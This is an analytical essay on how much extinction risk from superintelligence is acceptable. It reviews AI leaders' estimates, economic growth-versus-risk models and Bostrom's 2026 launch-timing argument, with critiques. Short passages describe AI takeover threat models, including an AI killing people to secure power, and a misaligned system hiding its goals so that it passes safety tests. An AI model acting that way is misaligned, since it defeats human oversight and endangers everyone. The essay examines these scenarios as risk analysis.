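Dario Amodei's published figures range from 10% to 25%. According to Scher and colleagues, these are estimates of the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has said 10%, and Elon Musk has said 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and no longer builds AI for a company, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

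These numbers became widely known in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said the company still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence.

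Axios explains that people inside an AI company may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside hear a level of risk that nobody would accept from an aircraft. The uncertainty is a reason to learn more before launching, but it doesn't lower the 10% for someone who has to decide today.

The estimates don't all measure the same event. Hubinger's covers ten years, and Amodei's includes disasters that many people might survive. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that most people could then die. Better safety work would change his forecast, which treats losing control and dying as separate outcomes. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives reasons why an AI might kill large numbers of people, for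 instance to make its takeover more likely to succeed or to stay in power. An AI without such a reason might take control and leave many people alive, so the probability of takeover can be higher than the probability of extinction.

An estimate for the whole world also differs from a launch risk. Suppose Amodei thought that Anthropic was as likely to launch first as all its rivals combined, and that its AI would have a 10% risk and theirs 40%. He would then put the overall risk at 25%, and could believe that Anthropic was reducing it. His estimate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that he would launch an AI with a 25% risk.

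People who estimate the risk may still think it is unacceptable. Carlsmith joined Anthropic while saying that no company should impose a double-digit risk, and Scher and colleagues cite estimates of around 10% as a reason to halt. Working at an AI company is some evidence of how much risk a person will tolerate, but it mainly shows that they think leaving would not make things better. Musk has suggested that he takes part because superintelligence would come even without him.

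### Why the limits are so far apart

Russell's lower figure and Yudkowsky's 50% differ by a factor of 500 million. The limits make more sense beside the alternative that each person had in mind:

| Who | Limit | What they compare the risk with |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Between one in a billion and one in 100 million, for extinction | The risk people accept from a nuclear reactor |
| Compton, reportedly | Three in a million, for vaporising the Earth | A Nazi victory |
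| Scher and colleagues | Below 10%, for extinction | A worldwide halt, and safety rules in other industries |
| Yudkowsky | Below 50%, for a billion deaths | Near-certain death from somebody else's AI |

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives an example that belongs at the top of the table. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You refuse, because the alternative is a safe five-minute wait. In break-even terms, W is almost exactly 1, so almost no risk is worth taking. Most ordinary safety limits come from situations like this, such as when a reactor is too dangerous to run but people can get their electricity another way.

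Now suppose a lorry with no brakes is coming up behind the taxi and has a 50% chance of killing everyone in it. The passengers should agree to the jump at a 1% risk of death, and even at 40%. They value their lives as much as before, but waiting is no longer safe. People who build AI despite a risk of 10% or 25% usually believe they are in this situation. The comparison makes their case look too strong in one respect, because AI companies respond to one another, whereas the lorry is not speeding up in response to the taxi. A government might also be able to stop the other companies.

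Even a government that could stop every developer would not choose Russell's limit by break-even reasoning. In Binder's model, if the launch risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait for it to reach one in 100 million only if all other existential dangers together come to about one in a billion a year. Binder's example used 0.1% a year, a million times as much. So I don't think humanity as a whole should wait for the risk to fall to Russell's figure, unless the world first becomes far safer in other ways.

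Russell's limit makes more sense as a condition for licensing a private company. The company chooses the risk and takes much of the profit, while everyone else shares the danger without agreeing to it, so there is a case for a much stricter limit than a break-even calculation would give. But no series of tests could establish a risk as low as one in 100 million. A developer could meet the limit only with a theoretical argument, like the one that convinced Bethe that the air could not burn, and that argument would have to be almost certainly correct. If one such argument in a thousand contains a fatal mistake, the argument cannot establish a risk below one in a thousand. With present knowledge of AI, the limit would in effect be a ban.

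Someone who defends a high limit must show that holding back is as dangerous as they claim and that they can't make it safer. Altman and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but neither signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. They may have thought that a prohibition would fail or do harm, but a worldwide halt would do more than any other alternative to reduce the risk they could justify taking.

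## Economists on growth against extinction, 2024 to 2026

The break-even calculations so far have given every good outcome a value of 1, regardless of how much better life with AI would be than life without it. Economists weigh wealth against death by looking at how much income people give up for safety. Applied to AI, this method has produced acceptable extinction risks ranging from practically zero to more than 90%. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses its value and whether AI would also help people live longer.

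### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. In his first model a planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who wants the greatest expected welfare, chooses the number of years T to run the AI. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors live at the new standard forever. If consumption starts at c₀, grows at a rate g and the hazard rate is δ, then

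consumption afterwards: c = c₀ × exp(gT)

chance of survival = exp(−δT).

Let u(c) be the welfare a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The planner maximises exp(−δT) × u(c). Running the AI for another year adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from a little extra consumption, and it costs a chance δ of losing u(c). The planner should therefore continue as long as

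δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000, so v(c) starts at about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the planner runs the AI until v(c) reaches 10. With a 2% hazard, the stopping point is 5, which is below the starting value, so the planner never switches the AI on.

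The time it takes v to climb from 6 to 10 depends on a parameter γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones uses a standard function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

He sets the constant ū so that v is 6 today. With a 1% hazard and today's consumption counted as 1, the results are:

| γ | Welfare from a year of life | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
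|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to a year's welfare, so further growth is always worth some risk. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the next adds 0.25, and even infinite wealth can't raise a year's welfare above 7. People who already have 6 could therefore lose far more than they could gain. Jones (2025) makes the same point in a set of slides: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone."

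By the same reasoning, poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. If γ is 2, someone with half the average consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%, while someone with twice the average would not want it switched on. The people who build AI are mostly rich, so on this model they should be unusually cautious. Next to the 33% result in his slides, Jones suggests one reason they are not, which is that entrepreneurs may not be very averse to risk.

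### When AI also saves lives

Jones's second model is closer to the launch decision. The planner faces a single risk at the moment of launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. A successful launch raises growth to 10%, or brings a "singularity", which here means infinite consumption at once. It may also halve the death rate. The break-even risk is

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare after a successful launch).

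| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption lifts a year's welfare from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14.3%, if living standards otherwise stood still. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once the planner has discounted the future, so the break-even risk halves to 7.1%.

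Saving lives makes so much difference because an extra year of life, unlike an extra television, keeps its value as people get richer. The planner in effect discounts the future by 2% a year, and one percentage point of that is the yearly chance of dying. Halving the death rate cuts the discount to 1.5%, which makes the same stream of welfare worth a third more. That justifies a 25% risk of extinction even if AI doesn't make anyone richer. The case for accepting high risks in Bostrom's 2026 paper rests largely on this point.

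Jones warns that these numbers depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse and would want lower limits. The model also has no option to wait while safety improves, which is the choice Binder's formula was made for. A blog post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a pause to Jones's analysis. After an error in its code was corrected in August 2025, its results showed that pausing is the best course in some cases.

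### How much to spend on safety

If AI is coming anyway, a planner can still pay to make it less dangerous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending at least 5% of GDP a year if the money eliminated the risk.

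Jones's model allows for less effective spending. It has a single risk of extinction, ten years from now, which is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. A year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and another year's GDP would eliminate half of what remained of that part. With γ at 2 and no weight on future generations, he calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average optimal spending is above 8% of GDP. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

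The baseline figures in this March 2025 draft look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP, but Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The model seems to count the cost of a ten-year programme as if it lasted one year. With that corrected, a planner who cares only about people now alive should, on the baseline assumptions, spend nothing against a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP a year against a 10% risk. For a 5% risk, which Jones cites as a median answer in a survey of AI researchers, the figure would be 8.3%. The case for spending a great deal still stands for anyone who accepts the researchers' estimates, but it depends on them more than the draft suggests.

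### Growiec and Prettner's cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first circulated in 2025, spell out the ways in which things could go wrong. They break the danger into four steps:

- AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people (probability p₁).
- It takes over the most important decisions (p₂).
- Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃).
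- Its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄).

The chance of doom is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each step has a probability of one half, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps and offer their own numbers only as illustrations. They also describe how a takeover might end badly. The AI might ignore people, or provide what they asked for but leave out something they need, such as fresh water. It might supply something lethal along with the rest, or let the side effects of growth build up until they killed people. It might also stop working after people had come to depend on it to survive.

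A successful takeover, on the other hand, could bring growth of 20% to 30% a year, because slow human decisions would no longer hold the economy back. Growiec and Prettner compare this with 1.75% growth and no takeover. At a discount rate of 3% a year, their planner would accept these risks of immediate extinction:

| γ | Growth of 5% after takeover | Growth of 30% after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
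| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0012% |

They consider 1.5 a realistic value for γ. At that value, faster growth hardly matters, because even infinite growth would raise the limit only to about 0.36%. They also tried γ = 0.7, at which the planner facing 30% growth would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones's limits for γ above 1 are also low, but much higher than these. Much of the gap comes from how the two papers value a year of life. Jones sets that value at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set welfare to zero at a bare subsistence level, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. When γ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, and people already have 99.5% of the welfare that wealth could give them. If we use Jones's figure of six in the same calculation, people have only 75%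 of the maximum, and the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

I find Jones's figure more believable because it is based on the values governments use when deciding how much to spend on safety. A γ above 1 limits how much growth can be worth, but that alone doesn't make the acceptable risk tiny.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption a planner would give up for safety. Even with γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% every year, forever, to escape a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because the economy is growing by 30% a year, so consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years.

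### Whether faster progress is safer

All these models treat growth as the reward for taking a risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth can itself make humanity safer. Suppose the yearly danger depends only on what technology exists. The total danger is then

the sum, over all levels of technology, of (hazard rate at that level × years spent there).

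Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology. At a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving a dangerous period that lasts 100 years and a 90% chance if it lasts 50. Stopping progress halfway through is the worst choice, because the danger then continues indefinitely. If the hazard rate never falls at any level of technology, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, so faster progress doesn't reduce the chance of long-run survival.

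As people get richer, they value further consumption less and their lives more, so they give up more for safety and the danger may eventually fall. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, it falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving for good only if γ is above 1. The same preference that made Jones's planner turn down gambles can therefore make a rich society safe. In one example, with γ at 1.5 and a hazard rate of about 0.1% today, the danger peaks in roughly 25 years and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

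The result applies to technology as a whole and can fail if only some parts speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies and tools improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates. Survival is possible if technology advances slowly enough, but above some speed catastrophe becomes certain. They also assume policy responds well to the danger, and acknowledge work arguing that present policy is far from the best available.

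The argument is weaker still for step risk. Speed doesn't change the total risk if each new technology is equally risky however fast people introduce it, and it raises the total if hurrying makes each one riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without any policy response, doubling the speed leaves the total risk unchanged when ζ is 1, doubles it when ζ is 2, and cuts it by 29% when ζ is one half.

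Policy can help here too, since a society that faces more danger at once has more reason to pay for protection. Once it has started paying, a brief burst of speed lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1),

where β measures how strongly the danger falls as people give up consumption. With the values from their example, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. But this assumes that one precaution can cover several new technologies at the same time. Testing sewage for new diseases works like that, while safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately does not.

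Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a good argument against halting technology in general, but it gives little support for launching a superintelligence sooner. The launch is a step risk, meaning that the danger comes from the transition itself rather than from the time spent waiting, and safety research may not speed up to match an earlier launch.

### What depends on the utility function

In all the papers, the prospect of getting richer can justify only a limited risk when γ is above 1, even if growth is infinite. There is no such limit when γ is 1 or less. Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of γ are above 1, but caution that these estimates describe individuals and that nobody knows whether the same number should apply to a gamble with the whole species. A few political leaders or company heads may make the decision, and they may be far less averse to risk than everyone else.

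The value of longer lives depends much less on γ. In Jones's table, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to between a quarter and a third whether γ is 2 or 3. Growiec and Prettner don't quantify this, but they accept that the gamble would look better on any of their assumptions if AI made other causes of extinction less likely. The case for safety spending also holds when γ changes, though the amount depends heavily on how large the risk is and how effectively the spending reduces it.

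The papers differ most in how they treat people not yet born. Jones's spending model leaves them out of its baseline. Growiec and Prettner include later years but discount them. With γ at 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, a planner who rejects a 0.3% risk of extinction today would accept certain extinction 196 years after the takeover. The two limits are equivalent because, at that discount rate, the years after the first 196 make up only 0.28% of the total value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner may also discount the future, but they judge the result by whether humanity survives indefinitely, which matters to every later generation.

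*The A.I. Dilemma* counts the welfare of everyone alive at each date, but discounts future welfare. Reducing the discount almost to zero gives future people much more weight, which can lower or raise the acceptable risk depending on what AI does. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

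The 91% figure should not persuade anyone who cares about the long-term future, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. Halving the death rate then makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year forever, so after 1,000 years it is about 150 times what it would otherwise be. He replies with a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, but the acceptable risk is then only 50%. Even that result requires room for twice as many people. If land or energy limits how many can be alive at once, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived stays the same. A planner who counts every year of life equally would then have no reason to risk extinction for longer lives.

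## Bostrom's 2026 case for accepting high risk, and the replies

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when the people now alive should want a superintelligence. He adopts the person-affecting view, on which people who are never born lose nothing, so it doesn't matter that longer lives may crowd out births. It would matter on the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. Bostrom argued in 2003 that safety wins on the impersonal view whenever it conflicts with speed, but he leaves that view out of the new paper. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status.

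Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die during the operation, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up, and a successful operation would give the patient many more years of life. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who refuses to play is safe.

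### Now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. Bostrom supposes that a friendly superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%. The average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if

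(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that p has to be below about 97%. In the break-even calculation, this amounts to counting 1,400 years as a good outcome worth 1, so that holding back forever is worth only W = 40/1,400, or about 0.03.

If success added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would be 67%. The exact figure of 1,400 matters less than the assumption about medicine, since even 400 years would give a break-even risk of 90%. But if there were a 20% chance that people would learn to stop ageing without a superintelligence, and so live 1,400 years anyway, holding back would give people 312 years on average and the break-even risk would fall to 78%.

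Bostrom titles his table of these figures "Acceptable AI-risk", but he does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He later told a reader that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. The 97% figure also applies only if the sole alternative is never to launch, but most people who want to delay superintelligence hope to build a safer one later.

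### When to launch

The next model allows for waiting. It has four inputs:

- p₀ is the launch risk today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a yearly fall of 10% gives r = 0.105.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

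If the launch happens after t years, a person can expect to live for

(1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ × exp(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term is the time the person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk but gives the person more time to die first. These effects balance, once the ordinary life lived in the meantime is counted too, when the launch risk has fallen to

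p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The time it takes to get there is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If this comes out negative, the risk is already low enough to launch immediately.

Suppose the launch risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Then p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%, and the best time to launch is in 9.4 years, when the risk reaches that level. About 21% of people would die during the wait. A given person would have a 64% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% for an immediate launch, and life expectancy would rise from 700 years to about 910. Waiting for the risk to fall to 1% would take 37 years, and so many people would die in that time that life expectancy would be only about 570 years, which is worse than launching immediately.

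| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough. If it hardly falls at all, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

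### Why the answer is so far from Binder's

Binder's formula for the risk to accept is b/(b + k), where b is humanity's yearly chance of extinction from other causes and k is the rate at which the launch risk falls. Bostrom's formula has almost the same form, with m₀ and r replacing b and k. He also subtracts m₁, because people still occasionally die after a successful launch and because the years before it also have value.

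When the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 1% in Binder's example and about 19% in Bostrom's. Nearly all of the difference comes from the hazard rate, since Binder used 0.1%, the yearly chance that humanity dies out, and Bostrom used 2.5%, the yearly chance that an individual dies. Putting 2.5% into Binder's formula also gives 19%. The results differ because Binder was trying to save humanity and Bostrom's paper is about saving the people alive today, not because they disagree about how dangerous AI is or how quickly safety work progresses.

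The 2.5% is itself too high for the next few decades. Bostrom gets it by assuming that a person with 40 years left on average is equally likely to die in any of them. At that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year. The actual rate is only about 0.75% a year, because most people are not yet old. If we put 0.75% into his formula, the risk at which to launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and getting there from 50% takes about 20 years instead of nine. (The 6% would rise somewhat during the wait, as the people now alive grew older.)

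The same thing happens with a single person. Suppose a 30-year-old has a 0.1% chance of dying this year, and the chance doubles every eight years. That person has about 45 years left on average, slightly more than in the paper. But most of the risk of dying comes late, so waiting is not very dangerous at first. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this person should want a launch in 21 or 22 years, at a risk of about 5%. That is much more than Binder's 1% but about a quarter of the figure in the paper.

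### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as this year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes the centuries after a successful launch worth much less. He then also supposes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he adds risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He bases its strength on studies of how people value additional years of life.

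| Assumptions | Wait if the risk is 20%, falling 10% a year | Wait if it is 50%, falling 10% a year | Wait if it is 50%, falling 1% a year | Break-even risk against never launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 44% |
| The same, and life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None | 72% |
| The same, and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 61% |

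The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from his formulas. His conclusion that these changes don't overturn the basic result is fair when safety improves by 10% a year, since the wait from a starting risk of 50% stays between about seven and eleven years. But discounting alone cuts the 97% acceptable risk by more than half. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years and 40 years are worth about 18, so success would less than double the value of people's remaining lives. The highest figures therefore depend on people today valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one next year.

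Even if life after the launch would be infinitely good, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34%, assuming a 3% discount rate and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year. With a reward that large, almost nothing matters except the chance of reaching it, and waiting increases that chance while the risk is high. People who discount the future more should wait longer if life afterwards would be no better than life now, because they care less about the extra centuries, but they should launch sooner if it would be twice as good, because they want the better life quickly.

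### A short pause at the end

In the previous models, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built a system that could be launched. Until then, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have that system, they can run it in confinement, look for failures, and raise its abilities slowly while they watch. They can also use it to help with the research. He calls this period of faster progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to end as researchers solve the easier problems.

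He therefore divides the time after the system is ready into four stages. In the first, which lasts 0.3 years, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year. In the second, which lasts a year, it falls by 25%. Together these stages remove almost half of the risk in 16 months. The risk then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. If the system were ready today and the slower figure applied to the third stage, the best pauses would be:

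| Launch risk when the system is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

The lengths of the stages largely determine these answers. The first three stages end after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, which are exactly the pauses in the table. Bostrom chose those lengths to illustrate the idea and does not claim to have measured them. The model gives a good reason to save a pause for when it would be most useful, but it is weak evidence that a little over a year would be enough.

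The best length for the pause also depends on how the death rate changes. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise it than lower it, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce, while medical advances would take longer to reach most people. If the death rate doubled, the best pause at an initial risk of 80% would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6. If a treatment for ageing arrived first and brought death rates down to the level he expects after a launch, the best pause at an initial risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

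Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the ability to build the system quickly and then pause before they launch it. In one of his examples, the system would normally be ready in five years. The launch risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year until then. If people could speed up development as much as they liked, they should have the system ready today, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready.

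This is risky advice if the pause might not happen. Using the same figures, and ignoring discounting, a living person's chance of reaching a successful launch would be:

| | With the pause | Without the pause |
|---|---|---|
| System ready today | 72% | 50% |
| System ready in five years | 68% | 54% |

By this measure, speeding up is worthwhile only if the pause is at least 55% likely. Even if the pause is guaranteed, the benefit disappears if people die at today's rate of 0.75% a year, because the chances are then 73% with speeding up and 76% without. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, if anyone is clearly leading. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement with competitors, and racing to build the system seems a poor way to prepare for that agreement.

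### Letting tests decide

Developers will not know the launch risk exactly, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. When the system is ready, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces it in the same four stages as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

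Just before the first test, a little over two months into the pause, the average risk is 40%. A pass should lower the developers' estimate to 24%, and a failure should raise it to 64%. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. If the system is ready today and progress later slows to 5% a year, the average delay is 1.4 years for a system whose true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years for one whose true initial risk was 99%.

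Tests can lower or raise the launch risk. In that scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and reduce the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress later slows only to 10% a year, they shorten the average wait by about two years and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both policies are better than a fixed pause by Bostrom's measure, because he counts years of life as well as the chance of catastrophe. He admits that the tests can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

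The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't deliberately pass. Häggström warns, in a discussion of Amodei's views, that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems passed as often as the safe ones, the developers would learn nothing from a pass, and a policy of launching after several passes would make them launch those systems sooner.

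### Priority for the worse-off

Individuals can differ widely from these averages. By the formula for p*, if the launch risk falls by 10% a year, someone with a 5% chance of dying this year should accept a launch risk of about 32%, and a seriously ill person with a 20% chance of dying should accept about 65%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so in his model that person loses nothing by waiting another year. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

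Many theories of justice give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would mostly benefit from one. People in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

It is less clear whether old people are worse off than young ones. They have fewer years left, but they have already lived more. Bostrom rejects the idea that the years they have already lived weaken their claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, when there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just from having lived less so far. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because the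 young will benefit from decades of medical progress and people much older than 80 have already lived longer. This again favours an earlier launch in those countries, though he is unsure about poor ones.

The main exception is the view that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. On that view, the launch should come much later, because the old have little to gain from it and the young have a great deal to lose. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which a friendly superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

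The argument from priority also works only if the benefits reach the people it is meant to help. Bostrom says his paper does not cover who would gain most from a successful launch, such as the citizens of the leading country or the people who took part. If rich people got the treatments decades before poor people, the poor would bear the full risk of an early launch for a much smaller and later reward. Many of today's old and sick might die before the treatments reached them.

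### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom then considers how attempts to change the date could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If people ignore warnings and no disaster follows, later warnings may lose credibility. A badly designed law could create paperwork without reducing the danger, and an exemption for national security could move the work into the military. If only some countries stop, development may continue in the least cooperative ones. If all countries agree to stop, some may cheat, or accuse others of cheating and start a conflict.

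Other dangers arise if a pause succeeds. Enforcing it might require a global system of control that becomes totalitarian. Computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. Meanwhile, people would stay exposed to dangers that a better AI could have removed. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even without such weakness of will, the people in charge at any time may be healthy enough to prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may feel the same.

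Bostrom gives no probabilities for the dangers of a pause that he lists, so the length of the list is not evidence that a pause would do more harm than good. Several of the dangers can't happen together. For example, a pause that everyone ignores will not produce a totalitarian enforcement system. He mentions only a few possible side benefits, such as more money for safety research, and doesn't compare the list with the ways an unpaused race could go wrong. The list is more useful as a guide to designing a pause. He prefers one in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra precautions, because that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. If two countries are level, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

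### The sum doesn't care who dies

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the launch risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader pointed out that, by the simple calculation, a launch certain to kill almost eight billion people could then be an improvement. Suppose an AI would kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. The average person would get 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now.

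The model gives the same result for this case as for one in which everybody faces the same 97% risk and either all die or all live. If nobody knew beforehand who would survive, each person would have the same prospects in both cases, and anyone who accepted one gamble would have reason to accept the other. That may be a reason to reject both. The kind of risk aversion Bostrom considers helps only a little. Without discounting, it lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 93%. Giving priority to the worse-off would count against killing most people for the benefit of a few, but he uses priority only to argue about timing. Jones's result that halving the death rate justifies a large risk of extinction has the same weakness, because he also adds up years of life regardless of who gets them.

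### Future generations and what people want

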